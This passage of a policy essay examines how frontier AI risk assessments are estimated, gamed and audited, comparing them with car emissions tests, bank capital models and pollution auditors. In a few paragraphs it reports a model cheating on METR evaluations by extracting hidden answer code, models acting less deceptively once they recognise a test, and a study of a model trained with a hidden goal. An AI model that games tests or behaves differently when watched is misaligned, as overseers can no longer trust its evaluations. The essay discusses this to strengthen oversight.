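*highest expected successes = 30 × 0.05 × 3 = 4.5 a year*

The lower figure means one successful attack in about 67 years, and the upper one means nine every two years. They differ by a factor of 300, although nobody in this example holds an extreme view. If the law covers only the harm that the model adds, the range is from zero to three extra successes a year. The low end is zero because a multiplier of 1 means no uplift.

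Assessors usually narrow such a range by simulation. A computer picks a random value for each input, multiplies the values, and repeats this many thousands of times. Few runs combine the most attempts with the highest success rate and the greatest uplift, so most results fall well inside the extremes. But assessors must assume how likely each value is and whether the inputs rise and fall together, because the experts' ranges don't contain that information. The table gives the results for three sets of assumptions.

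| Assumption about values within each range | Do the inputs move together? | Middle 90% of results | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal ratios are equally likely (3 to 6 attempts is as likely as 6 to 12) | No | 0.05 to 1.35, a 27-fold range | 0.42 |
| Equal ratios are equally likely | Yes, completely | 0.02 to 3.4, a 170-fold range | 0.79 |
| Equal amounts are equally likely (3 to 6 attempts is half as likely as 6 to 12) | No | 0.13 to 2.4, an 18-fold range | 0.91 |

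If the legal limit were an average of one success every two years, or 0.5 a year, the model would pass in the first row and fail in the other two, even though the experts gave the same answers in all three. An assessor who wanted to please a client could choose the first row and defend that choice with reasonable arguments.

The inputs are probably correlated to some extent. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model good at writing malware is probably also good at helping it escape detection. Modelling these links properly takes a lot of work, because five inputs have ten pairs that might be connected and ten inputs have 45. Experts would also have to estimate the strength of each link, and they might do that badly.

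Simulation also can't correct for scenarios that nobody included. If an assessor models nine kinds of attack and criminals invent a tenth, the total risk estimate will be too low, however many simulations the assessor runs. The workshop participants therefore thought that many current methods in effect produce a lower bound, which is a poor basis for declaring a model safe.

### Whether the tests themselves are sound

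Experts need good evidence about what a model can do, and even this evidence can depend on choices that look like technicalities. In June 2026, METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled human would take to do the software tasks that the model completes half the time.

The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. When METR counted cheating as failure, as it usually does, it estimated a time horizon of about 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40 hours). The estimate rose to 71 hours (13 to 11,400) when METR excluded the attempts that involved cheating, and to more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR did not consider any of these estimates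 a robust measurement.

Whether cheating on a test should count as failure depends on the harm being assessed. A model that steals the answer should fail a test of whether it can do a software engineer's job. But if the test is meant to show whether the model could help criminals break into a power grid, finding an unexpected way through is evidence that it could. A regulator could make results easier to compare by ordering everyone to count cheating as failure, but that rule would discard this evidence.

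METR still concluded that the model was not far beyond the state of the art and would not fully automate AI research, based on the long-term trend and other test scores that OpenAI supplied. That seems reasonable, but it was a judgement about several kinds of evidence, and a regulator that approved only the time-horizon formula could not have used it.

The harness can affect a result as much as the scoring method does. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games in which a model has to work out the rules. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the model's best score was 62.7% in a standard harness and 99.9% in another. In the standard harness, the model carried forward only the notes it chose to keep. The other harness also preserved the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condensed long conversations. With its reasoning effort set to "none", the model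 scored 35.2% in the standard harness and 96.7% in the other.

In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already described a similar effect with another model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Yet people still compared scores from different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says that TNW's own launch coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness.

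Puzzle games don't measure danger, but a hacking test would have the same problem. The standard harness is better for comparing developers. To estimate risk, an assessor should use the best harness attackers could realistically obtain, because criminals have no reason to use a weaker one. An approved method would probably have to require both harnesses, as ARC Prize now does on its leaderboard.

A model can also do well on tests without helping people much in practice. Frontier models outperform experts on some written tests of biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, 2026) examined whether language models help beginners in the laboratory. The study randomly assigned 153 novices to work with language models or with the internet alone, on tasks that together resemble the process of making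 a virus from genetic material.

Hong and colleagues found no significant difference on the main measure, completing the core tasks. About nine people succeeded in all, 5.2% of those with language models and 6.6% of those without. For a typical single task, they estimated that the models multiplied the chance of success by 1.4. The interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models might have made novices somewhat less likely to succeed or more than twice as likely.

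The trial is good evidence that written tests can overstate practical help, but not that today's models are safe. It used models from mid-2025, had too few successes to rule out a substantial benefit, and tested only beginners, while governments also worry about people with more experience.

Trials like this one can still improve a risk model by checking one of its inputs, which Jackson and colleagues call partial validation. But in the power-grid example, even a perfect measurement of uplift would only narrow the range from 300-fold to 100-fold. The remaining uncertainty comes from the number of attempts and their success rate without AI, which no test of the AI model can measure.

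### Whether to approve a rough method now

The case for waiting is that approval would give AI risk estimates more authority than they deserve. A developer could tell a court or a customer that its model was rated safe under a government-approved method, even though a different, equally defensible assumption would have produced the opposite result. Jackson and colleagues note that nobody can validate a risk model without outcomes to test it against, and that these models are meant to prevent those outcomes.

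Supporters of quantification reply that developers will in any case decide whether to release their models, and that they now do so largely by private judgement. *Quantitative AI risk assessment* argues that thresholds expressed in words, such as "meaningful" assistance to novices, can be read in different ways and are easy to revise when they become inconvenient. A rough common method would force every developer to write down how many attackers it assumes and how often it expects its safeguards to work, so that outsiders could dispute specific numbers.

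The essay's main precedent is nuclear power. When work on the WASH-1400 study began, one adviser asked, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?" Critics attacked the result, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission partly rejected it in 1979. But the study had found that seemingly minor events contributed more to the risk than the major accidents regulators had focused on, and the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island began with such events. Probabilistic assessment is now a foundation of nuclear safety, and the commission uses a benchmark of less than one damaged core per 10,000 reactor-years.

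This is a strong argument for making developers produce and publish estimates, but a weaker one for approving the method. The commission did not adopt a general policy of using probabilistic assessment in its decisions until 1995, after two decades of criticism and revision, even though it had records of pump and valve failures to work with. A law can require developers to disclose their assumptions without certifying the calculations based on them.

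Whether approval is justified also depends on what the estimate is for. A method that is very poor at predicting the number of attacks may still be useful for choosing between safeguards. In the grid formula, a filter that stops half of all attempts halves the expected successes, whether the starting figure is 0.015 or 4.5. Jackson and colleagues make the same point about whole models, which can give different estimates of the damage but point to the same precaution as the most helpful. Even this ranking can be wrong if attackers respond to the filter by trying twice as often, which would cancel its benefit.

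The FRONTIER Act requires an estimate of the size of the risk itself, which is much harder to produce. In the earlier pandemic example, a tenfold difference in the estimate decided whether the model passed. SaferAI's human and simulated experts differed by more than a factor of ten about ransomware, even though there are years of victims and police reports to draw on. No current method is likely to estimate the risk of an AI-assisted pandemic more reliably.

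A regulator could still use a rough method when the whole range of estimates falls on one side of the limit. If the public would accept no more than one successful grid attack in 100 years, the model in the 300-fold example fails on even the most optimistic assumptions. If the limit were one in ten years, the range would fall on both sides of it, and nobody could tell whether the model passes. Congress would then have to decide who bears the burden of proof. Developers have little reason to reduce the uncertainty if uncertain cases pass, but if those cases fail, the regulator may block almost every new model, including many that would have done no harm.

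## Whether fixed methods or firms' own models are more easily gamed

If uncertain cases fail, developers have more reason to make their estimates look good. A developer assessed by a fixed, public method could train its model to fail at breaking into the prescribed replica grid while keeping it just as useful against real grids. If developers can choose their own methods, one could leave its model unchanged and lower its risk estimate by assuming two criminal groups instead of 20.

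Firms in other industries have gamed both fixed methods and their own models, and researchers have measured the results. European carmakers learned to do well on a fixed laboratory test. German banks understated their risks using models that they had built and supervisors had approved.

### European cars and a fixed test

Until 2017, new cars in the European Union got their official carbon dioxide figures from the New European Driving Cycle (NEDC). In this test, a car on rollers in a laboratory followed a set pattern of speeds for about 20 minutes, and every manufacturer knew the pattern in advance. The figures mattered because EU climate targets for cars apply to official emissions, not to emissions on the road.

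The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research group, compared the official figures with real fuel use. Its sources included fuel cards, road tests by car magazines and records kept by motorists. It calculated

*gap = (real-world emissions − official emissions) / official emissions*

The gap between cars' laboratory and on-road results grew from 8% in 2001 to 38% in 2014, according to the Global Fuel Economy Initiative's *From Laboratory to Road*. A later update, ICCT's *From laboratory to road*, covered about 1.3 million cars in eight countries and put the gap at 39% in 2017. Driving styles vary, but ICCT's *From Laboratory to Road* (2016) argues that large samples still reveal clear trends.

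Between 2001 and 2017, average official emissions fell 30%, from 170 to 119 grams per kilometre. Adding back the gap between official and on-road emissions gives about 184 grams in 2001 and 165 in 2017, a fall of only 10%. Nearly two-thirds of the official improvement therefore did not occur in actual driving.

The gap probably grew because manufacturers got better at the test. For example, they could legally test a car with a fully charged battery and low-resistance tyres, and tune the engine for the speeds in the test cycle. The ICCT's drivers may have driven faster than average, but that would have inflated the gap in every year, so it cannot explain why the gap more than quadrupled.

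Volkswagen illegally installed software that detected emissions tests and turned the pollution controls fully on only during them. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides, according to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. Yacobucci (2015), of the Congressional Research Service, reported that Volkswagen had admitted installing this "defeat device" in nearly half a million American diesel cars.

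The affected cars went back to the 2009 model year, and all of them had passed the official test. DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* traces the discovery to 2014, when researchers at West Virginia University, working with the ICCT, raised questions about the cars' emissions in use. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) accused Volkswagen in September 2015. It then told manufacturers that it would add tests to detect defeat devices, according to Vehicle Service Pros' *EPA sends Notice of Violation of the Clean Air Act to Volkswagen* (2015).

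The EU replaced the NEDC in 2017 with a more realistic laboratory cycle, the WLTP. The gap between official and real-world CO2 emissions shrank, then began to grow again. Using records from German motorists, ICCT (2024) put it at 14.1% in 2022, which Clean Energy Wire (2024) reports was 80% more than when the WLTP began. European Commission data for cars registered in 2021 gave larger gaps, 23.7% for petrol and 18.1% for diesel, according to Agence Europe's *CO2 emissions from cars around 20% higher in real-life conditions*. The better test thus made official figures more accurate for a few years, before manufacturers started adapting to it.

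The EU also added a road test for nitrogen oxides, in which engineers attach portable equipment to a car and drive it in traffic. Software cannot easily recognise a test that looks like an ordinary journey, so this addressed Volkswagen's fraud more directly than a new laboratory cycle. The road test sets no limit for carbon dioxide, but since 2021 manufacturers have had to disclose fuel use from on-board meters in new cars, so officials can now measure that gap without relying on volunteers.

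### German banks and their own models

A bank must fund part of its lending with its shareholders' money, called capital, which absorbs losses when borrowers default. Under the first international agreement on bank capital, Basel I (1988), every loan in a broad category needed the same amount. The riskiest loans in each category paid more interest but needed no extra capital, so banks were rewarded for choosing them. Basel II, which took effect in Germany in 2007, let a bank estimate each borrower's probability of default with its own model once a supervisor had approved the model.

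The arrangement resembles the FRONTIER Act's plan for approving the methods that assessors propose. To get approval, a bank had to show that it had used a model internally for at least three years, and supervisors held back models that performed badly.

Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, studied German banks' move to internal models using the central bank's register of loans of at least €1.5 million. Of the 1,603 banks in their sample, only 45, mostly large ones, adopted them. Supervisors approved the models one portfolio at a time over several years, so the same bank had some loans under approved models and others still under standard weights. The bank estimated a probability of default for both groups, but the estimate affected its required capital only for loans under approved models.

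| Loans at the 45 banks, 2008 to 2012 | Under approved internal models | Still under standard weights |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly loan observations | 237,985 | 59,000 |
| Average predicted chance of default within a year | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Share that defaulted | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Average interest rate | 8.8% | 7.9% |

Banks' estimates were too low where a low estimate reduced the capital they had to hold, and slightly too high elsewhere. To rule out differences between borrowers as the cause, Behn and colleagues compared loans from different banks to the same company in the same year. Estimates under approved models were 22% to 29% lower than the others. Correcting a typical estimate by that much would raise the required capital by 12.5% to 17.5%.

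Under the capital formula, understating default risk reduced a bank's required capital most when the borrower already looked safe. In the quarter of loans with the lowest risk estimates, banks predicted that 0.06% would default, and 0.53% did. Banks with less capital also gave lower estimates for the same borrower than banks with plenty. If the formula had used actual default rates, the banks would have needed another €34.7 billion in capital for the unsecured part of these loans, or 76% more.

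The approved models were slightly better than the others at separating companies that would default from those that wouldn't. A supervisor who checked only whether a model ranked borrowers correctly would have been satisfied with models that understated the default risk of nearly every borrower.

Behn and colleagues do not allege fraud, but they note that banks charged higher interest rates on the loans with lower risk estimates, which suggests that the banks knew about the risk. They also consider a more innocent explanation, a winner's curse. The bank with the most optimistic view of a company may offer it the best terms and win its business, so the estimates on new loans come out too low even if every bank is honest. The evidence partly fits this explanation, because the understatement was worse on loans made after the reform, and banks did not noticeably lower their estimates for existing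 borrowers when a portfolio changed regime.

Competing AI assessors would face the same problem. Suppose three honest assessors would put the yearly risk from a model at one in 500, one in 1,000 and one in 4,000. If the developer knows roughly how each one works, it will hire the third. The regulator would then see mostly optimistic estimates, even though no assessor had lowered its estimate to please a client.

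Behn and colleagues doubt that government-written models would have solved the problem in Germany, because banks would have adapted to those too. In a later review, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2025) favour simpler rules such as a leverage ratio, which requires capital in proportion to a bank's total assets, however safe the bank claims they are.

### How bank regulators limited the abuse

Bank regulators have kept internal models but made them harder to abuse. For trading losses, the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach* compares each model's forecasts with actual results, which is known as backtesting. Every day, the model estimates a loss that the bank should exceed on only one day in 100. A day with a bigger loss is called an exception, and an accurate model should produce two or three exceptions over 250 trading days.

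A bank with up to four exceptions multiplies its modelled risk by 1.50 to get its capital requirement. The multiplier rises to 1.70 at five exceptions and 1.92 at nine. At ten it reaches 2.00, a third more than the starting level, and the supervisor may forbid the bank to use the model. The bank must also explain every exception. If a trading desk has more than 12 in a year, the bank must calculate that desk's capital by the standard method.

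These thresholds allow for bad luck. If days are independent, an accurate model will produce five or more exceptions in about 11% of years. A model that understates losses, so that the bank exceeds the limit on 3% of days, will produce that many in about 87% of years. The supervisor can therefore catch most such models within a year without understanding how they work, which is very useful when banks build hundreds of models.

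Loans give results much more slowly than trading, and a default may follow years after a bank makes the loan. Basel III therefore added a floor. Under the Basel Committee's *Calculation of minimum risk-based capital requirements*, a bank's total risk-weighted assets (its assets scaled by how risky they are) cannot fall below 72.5% of the total that standard methods would give. In the committee's example, a bank gets 76 with its own models, and the standard methods give 140:

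*floor = 0.725 × 140 = 101.5*

The bank must use 101.5. The floor limits how much a bank can gain from optimistic models, but it also penalises a bank whose assets are safe enough to justify 76. According to *Basel III output floor set to bind 24% of banks*, regulators expected the floor to constrain almost a quarter of banks by 2028.

Governments have been slow to apply the floor in full. The committee's timetable started in 2023, but Britain plans to begin in 2027 and finish by 2030, according to Eurofi's *Divergent global implementation of Basel III* (2025). Proposed American rules would not apply the floor to trading risks that banks still model themselves, according to Forvis Mazars' *Basel III*.

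Disclosure is a milder remedy. The Basel Committee's *Comparison of modelled and standardised RWA* requires every bank with internal models to publish the models' results each quarter beside those from the standard methods and explain the main differences. Investors can then see how much of a bank's apparent safety depends on its own models.

### What carries over to AI

Backtesting needs frequent outcomes, and AI catastrophes are far too rare. Suppose developers release 20 frontier models a year and the regulator counts each model's first year as one observation. The regulator would need more than 12 years to collect the 250 observations that a bank collects in one year. If the true risk were one catastrophe per 1,000 observations, the regulator would probably see none in those 250.

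A regulator could still backtest smaller claims. If a developer expects its safeguards to stop 90% of criminal attempts, testers can check that forecast by making 100 attempts of their own. If 30 succeed instead of about 10, the developer's estimate of added grid attacks should triple. The regulator could also raise that developer's other estimates until its forecasts improved, as the Basel multiplier does. But these checks could not show whether the developer had estimated the number of criminals correctly.

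A floor could work too, if there were a standard method. Suppose the developer's own method gives 0.008 added attacks a year and the standard method gives 0.04. A 72.5% floor would make the developer use 0.029, which exceeds a limit of 0.01 (one attack in 100 years), although its own estimate would have passed. But Basel's standard weights rest on a long record of defaults, while plausible AI estimates can differ by a factor of 300. If the standard method were wrong by that much, the floor would either block safe models or have no effect.

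An AI model can also learn to recognise tests during training without anyone intending it to, whereas Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to detect emissions tests. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported that frontier models sometimes recognised that they were being evaluated and were then less likely to act deceptively. METR's June 2026 tests of GPT-5.6 Sol showed how much a model can distort a result by cheating, but not how often models behave differently because they have recognised a test.

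To measure how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour, testers could run the same task as an obvious exercise and as a close copy of ordinary use. If the model misbehaves in five of 100 attempts at the exercise and 20 of 100 attempts at the copy, the exercise understates the rate of misbehaviour by a factor of four. Equal scores would be harder to interpret, because the model might have recognised both as tests. Letting developers choose their own methods would not avoid this difficulty, since their tests may be just as recognisable as the state's.

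### Four remedies and their costs

Secret test items, which Hassabis wants for his standards body, make it harder for a developer to train a model on the answers, but they don't prevent a model from recognising the style of a test. Once a model has attempted the items on the developer's own computers, the developer may also have a record of them, so the tester needs secure facilities or a steady supply of new items.

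The greater drawback of secrecy is the loss of public scrutiny. Outside experts could not notice that a replica grid was unrealistic or that an answer key was wrong, and a developer that failed could not properly contest the result. The ICCT could criticise the NEDC because the procedure was public. A regulator could reduce this problem by publishing the method and some sample tasks, letting a few independent experts inspect the rest, and releasing old tasks when it replaces them. Tasks about biological weapons might have to stay secret permanently.

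Unannounced checks are the closest equivalent to testing a car on the road. Testers could open ordinary customer accounts and see whether the safeguards block their requests. The developer could not prepare for a particular day, and the model would have fewer clues that it was in a test. But checks through customer accounts come after release, when some harm may already have happened, and they miss models that a developer uses only internally. Testers would also need legal protection for requests that look criminal, and the developer's security staff would waste time investigating them.

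If developers have to report results from a standard method beside their own, they can still use better methods, and officials can spot methods chosen because they give convenient results. If a developer's own risk estimate is a fifth of the standard one for every model it releases, officials would know to examine its method. But the developer has to pay for two assessments, and the public may notice only the lower estimate. Developers would also start training their models to do well on the standard test, so officials would need to change it regularly.

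Regulators could extend this idea by copying the design of the German study. They could have a second assessor estimate the risk from the same model, with no consequences for the developer. If the estimates used to decide releases are consistently lower than the second assessor's, incentives are probably affecting the results. The second assessor would need the same access as the first, which developers might resist.

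Requiring reasons for every departure from the standard method is the least burdensome remedy. A developer that assumed two criminal groups instead of the standard 20 would have to defend the change in writing, and a regulator could compare the reasons it gave for different models. But any competent firm can produce plausible reasons. German supervisors had detailed documentation for the banks' models and still approved ones that understated risk.

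### Fixing the assumptions and varying the tests

The 39% gap for cars and the 76% capital shortfall for banks measure different things, so they do not show whether fixed methods or firms' own models are easier to game. They do suggest applying different rules to different parts of a risk estimate.

A developer can train a model to score well on a known test, so the tests should change often and some should be secret. But training a model cannot reduce the number of criminals who want to attack power grids, or their chance of success without AI. If the state sets those two figures, developers can't pick ones that make their models look safer, and they can't use training to game them. Developers could still use a stronger harness or a new kind of evaluation, provided they also reported the standard result.

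Fixed assumptions can still be badly wrong. The EU calculates official emissions for plug-in hybrid cars partly from an assumed share of driving on electric power. According to ICCT's *On the way to ‘real-world’ CO2 values?*, plug-in hybrids' emissions on the road were about five times the official value in 2023, mainly because the assumed share was too high. A manufacturer could benefit from the error by selling more plug-in hybrids, without manipulating any test. Similarly, if an AI regulator assumed too low a number of criminals, every model would look safer than it was. The regulator would therefore need to publish its figure, with the evidence where possible, and revise it as police and intelligence agencies learned more.

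## Whether licensing makes assessors competent and independent

Even if the state fixed the number of criminals in the power-grid example, an assessor would still have to judge how hard to attack the replica grid, how to interpret the results and how much the safeguards reduce the risk. Supporters of licensing expect it to improve these judgements by making applicants demonstrate their skill before they start work, which can keep out people who lack it. They also expect it to deter dishonesty, because an assessor who softens a report to please a client may lose their licence. Evidence from American tax preparers gives some support to the claim about skill, but an experiment with pollution auditors in India casts doubt on the claim about honesty.

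### Tax preparers in Oregon

In most American states, anyone may prepare other people's tax returns for money. Oregon has licensed preparers since the 1970s and requires new preparers to complete a course and pass a state exam. In 2008 the Government Accountability Office (GAO) compared the accuracy of Oregon's returns with that of returns from the rest of the country, using returns for 2001 that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) had picked at random and examined. The GAO adjusted for other factors likely to affect accuracy.

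The odds that a paid preparer's return was accurate were about 72% higher in Oregon than for a comparable return elsewhere. If half of the comparable returns elsewhere were accurate, about 63% of Oregon's would be. Oregon returns also needed about $250 less correction on average.

California required preparers to register and take courses but not to pass an exam, and its returns were less likely to be accurate than those in the rest of the country. This suggests that registration does less than an exam to make returns accurate. But the GAO could not show that licensing caused Oregon's better results. Oregon's taxpayers may have kept better records, for example, and the study covered only one tax year, decades after licensing began.

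In 2011 the IRS issued rules that would have required hundreds of thousands of tax preparers to pass an exam and take yearly training. Three preparers sued, and in *Loving v. IRS* (2014) a federal appeals court ruled that the agency had no authority to license them. The IRS had relied on an 1884 law that lets the Treasury regulate people who represent others before it, and the court held that preparing a return is not representation. The court did not decide whether licensing works, and its ruling ended what would have been a national test of licensing. A federal agency that wanted to license AI assessors would need clear authority from Congress, which the FRONTIER Act would provide.

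Testing AI assessors is harder than testing tax preparers, because an examiner can work out the correct tax from the law and the taxpayer's records, but nobody knows the true risk from a frontier model. But some parts of an assessor's job do have right answers. For example, in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to investigate it. Three teams found the goal. The fourth, which could query the model but not see its internal workings or training data, did not.

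A regulator could set applicants a similar exam by planting a weakness in a model's safeguards and seeing who finds it. This would identify assessors who are good at testing models, but not those who are good at estimating how many criminals will attack a power grid. A licence based on the exam should therefore not imply the second skill.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, requires many polluting factories to hire an outside auditor every year. The state's environmental regulator certified these auditors, but each factory chose and paid its own. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) tested a different arrangement in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, a two-year study of 473 factories. They randomly assigned about half the factories to the new arrangement and left the rest under the old one.

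Under the new rules, the researchers assigned auditors to factories at random. The auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool, high enough to cover a proper audit. Independent technical staff remeasured the same pollutants at a random sample of factories. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but independent measurements put the figure at 59%. The auditors' readings clustered just below the limit, which honest mistakes would not explain. Auditors under the new rules were about 80% less likely to report that a factory met the limit when it did not.

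Factories under the new rules also cut their pollution by a modest average of about 0.2 standard deviations, and the dirtiest factories made the largest cuts. Better reports led to less pollution, presumably because owners expected the regulator to act on them.

Some auditors worked under both sets of rules, and they reported more truthfully at the factories where the researchers had assigned them. They had the same certificate and skills in both places, so who chose and paid them evidently mattered separately from any licence. The experiment can't show how much each change contributed, because random assignment, central payment and repeat measurements were introduced together. Certification might also have achieved more if the regulator had enforced it more strictly.

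A simple calculation shows why the threat of losing a licence may not keep an assessor honest. An assessor gains financially from softening a report if

*r × F > d × L*

where *r* is how much a harsh report lowers the chance that the client hires the assessor again, *F* is the value of that future work, *d* is the chance that the regulator catches the softening, and *L* is the value of the licence. Suppose that a harsh report lowers the chance of another contract by 40 percentage points, the contract is worth $2 million and the licence is worth $10 million. If the regulator catches 2% of soft reports, an assessor gains $800,000 on average from softening one and loses only $200,000.

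If repeat tests raised the chance of detection to 20%, the expected loss would rise to $2 million, and an honest report would be more profitable. Random assignment instead reduces the gain from a lenient report. If the client has no say in who gets the next contract, *r* is close to zero, so the assessor has little reason to be lenient even when the regulator rarely catches anyone.

### California's register of auditors

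California's AB 1405, which Governor Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, creates a register of AI auditors. The final text (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026) gives the Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2029 to open the register. From that date, nobody may offer, sell or carry out a "covered AI audit" without registering. A covered audit examines the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. The definition probably covers checking whether a developer follows its frontier AI framework, but perhaps not a test that only measures what a model can do. The law does not require any developer to hire an auditor.

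To register, an auditor pays a fee and gives the agency its contact details, any accreditations, a description of its services and a standard operating procedure. The procedure must name the standards the auditor applies and explain the basis for any claim that its methods are accurate, reliable or valid. The auditor may redact trade secrets.

AB 1405 sets no exam or minimum experience requirement and does not tell the agency to judge an auditor's procedure before registration. The agency must state on its website that registration is not an endorsement. Auditors must assign people who together have the necessary knowledge and skills, but the auditors themselves decide whether they have done so. A firm that had never tested a frontier model could apparently register in 2029, and its competence might go unexamined until somebody complained.

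The law is more specific about conflicts of interest:

- An auditor may not audit a company if a financial, business, employment or other relationship would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. A reasonable audit fee does not count as such a relationship.
- It may not audit its own work, such as a safeguard that it designed for the client.
- It may not assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the client with material responsibility for the subject of the audit.
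- Nobody conducting an audit may seek, negotiate or accept a job with the client while taking part in it.

An auditor's employee can still join the client the day after the audit ends. An earlier version of the bill would have made auditors wait 12 months, but the legislature removed that rule. Frontier developers pay very well, so an engineer who hopes to work for one has a reason not to offend it.

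Anyone can report an auditor's misconduct through the agency's website, and the auditor may not silence or punish employees who do. The agency may investigate and, for any violation, may remove the auditor from the register and refer it to the Attorney General. The agency must first give the auditor written notice and a chance to correct the problem or contest the removal. A removed auditor cannot sell covered audits, so removal is much like losing a licence.

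But somebody has to notice the misconduct. AB 1405 requires an auditor to give its report to the client, but not to the agency or the public. A client that received an overly favourable report would have no reason to complain, so complaints would have to come mainly from employees of the auditor or the client. The law does not provide for routine repeat tests, which in the Gujarat experiment could catch a false report without a whistleblower.

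AB 1405 treats licensed accountants differently. It deems them to have met its rules on independence and reporting if they follow their profession's standards, and the state's accountancy board investigates complaints against them. Accountants have much more experience than AI testers in managing conflicts of interest. But an accountancy exam doesn't assess whether someone can build a test harness, and the accountancy board may lack the expertise to judge a complaint that an accountant's harness was weak.

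### Whether a register is premature

The California Chamber of Commerce and several technology associations opposed an earlier version of AB 1405, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). The document quotes the Business Software Alliance, an industry group, on the main objection. The alliance argued that AI auditing was immature and lacked comprehensive standards for audits, a robust framework for auditors' conduct and enough resources to do the work. A critic could add that, until objective standards exist, the state cannot tell a good auditor from a bad one, and customers may trust a firm simply because it appears on an official list.

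Supporters replied that the field needs some structure before it can mature. TechEquity Action, an advocacy group, argued that the bill would help standardise auditing and spread good practice. Oakland Privacy expected new auditors to enter the market as demand grew, and thought a public list would help businesses find them. The committee also quoted a 2024 federal report which recommended that, where there are no agreed standards, auditors "show their work" so that others could evaluate them. AB 1405 requires this only in part, because an auditor can redact its procedure and does not have to publish its reports.

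The objection is a strong reason not to treat the register as evidence of skill. Under the final text, auditors must follow widely recognised standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available", which leaves them largely free where none exist. The objection is a much weaker argument against the rules on conduct. The state doesn't need to know how to estimate the risk of a cyberattack to forbid auditors from negotiating for jobs with their clients. The alliance's complaint that auditors lacked a framework for professional conduct is, if anything, a reason to pass such rules.

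### Independence under the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House of Representatives bill, would demand more of assessors than AB 1405 does. An applicant for a licence would have to show that it is independent of the whole AI industry, not only of its client. The Under Secretary would write conflict-of-interest rules requiring assessors to report their funding sources and revenue, and to check their staff and leaders for ties to the industry. Subcontractors would have to follow the same rules.

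The bill leaves the definition of a conflict of interest to those rules. For the separate compliance audit, it forbids the developer and the auditor to hold a financial interest in each other, and forbids any payment that depends on the audit's results. It contains no express bans of this kind for licensed assessors, although the Under Secretary could add them.

Even with those bans, a developer could reward a lenient assessor by hiring it again, because the bill lets each developer choose its own assessor. The bill does not set a minimum contract length or stop a developer from replacing an assessor after a harsh report. *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* (Germer, 2026) calls the bill a meaningful step forward but argues that oversight begins too late without records made at the time and truly independent verification.

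The table compares who controls the assessor under each arrangement.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the assessor? | Who pays? | Does anyone repeat the work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old rules | The factory | The factory | Not routinely |
| Gujarat, new rules | The researchers, at random | A central pool | Yes, for a random sample |
| AB 1405 | The client | The client | Not required |
| FRONTIER Act (bill), licensed assessor | The developer | The developer, apparently | If the Under Secretary orders it |

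The Under Secretary's power to order an extra assessment is the bill's closest equivalent to Gujarat's repeat measurements. It would deter lenient reports best if the Under Secretary ordered these assessments at random, sent a different assessor and compared the results, but the bill requires none of this. An Under Secretary who ordered extra assessments only after an incident would leave most lenient reports undetected.

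The GAO's yearly reports on the market for assessors would also cover assessors' independence from the AI industry and recommend ways to preserve it, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The GAO might find, for example, that developers tend to replace assessors after critical reports. Such a finding would be useful, but the GAO could not assign a different assessor or change who pays, so any remedy would have to come from Congress or the Under Secretary.

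The first GAO report might also come too early. It would be due a year after enactment, but the bill allows enough time for writing the rules, licensing assessors and hiring them that the GAO might have to publish it before any developer had hired an assessor.

None of these provisions fully addresses the Gujarat finding. Congress could do so by charging the largest developers a levy and having the Under Secretary assign and pay assessors. California's November recommendations raise the possibility of assigning assessors, but they are not law. Trahan's revision of the FRONTIER Act might still change its independence rules.

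Random assignment would probably work less well for AI than for factories. If only three assessors qualified, each would have a one in three chance of being assigned the same developer again, and all three could expect to assess every large developer before long. A lottery would also have to match specialists to risks, because a team expert in cyberattacks may know nothing about biological viruses.

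### Who could do the work

Few organisations can now test a frontier model for catastrophic risks, and their funding differs. METR, the non-profit that tested GPT-5.6 Sol, relies on donations and does not take payment from developers for its evaluations, but it needs their cooperation to test unreleased models. Irregular, a venture-backed security company, sells testing to developers. Large accounting firms have the staff to check records and controls, but would need to recruit or subcontract people who can attack a model. Government institutes have relevant skills, but using them would amount to state testing.

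The number of clients also limits the number of assessors. If five developers each pay a licensed assessor $2 million a year, the whole market is worth $10 million, enough for 20 specialists at $500,000 each. That might support one or two serious firms, too few for much competition or for a meaningful lottery. At $10 million per developer, the market could support five teams of 20. The largest developers could easily afford this, but no single developer has a reason to pay for assessors it isn't using. A levy could pay for the spare capacity.

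Extending assessments to more developers would increase demand for assessors. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute wants audits for all frontier developers, according to AP, and its director of US policy, Nat Purser, warned that oversight gets harder as models become more powerful. More clients would let more assessors stay in business, but at first those assessors would compete for the same few specialists.

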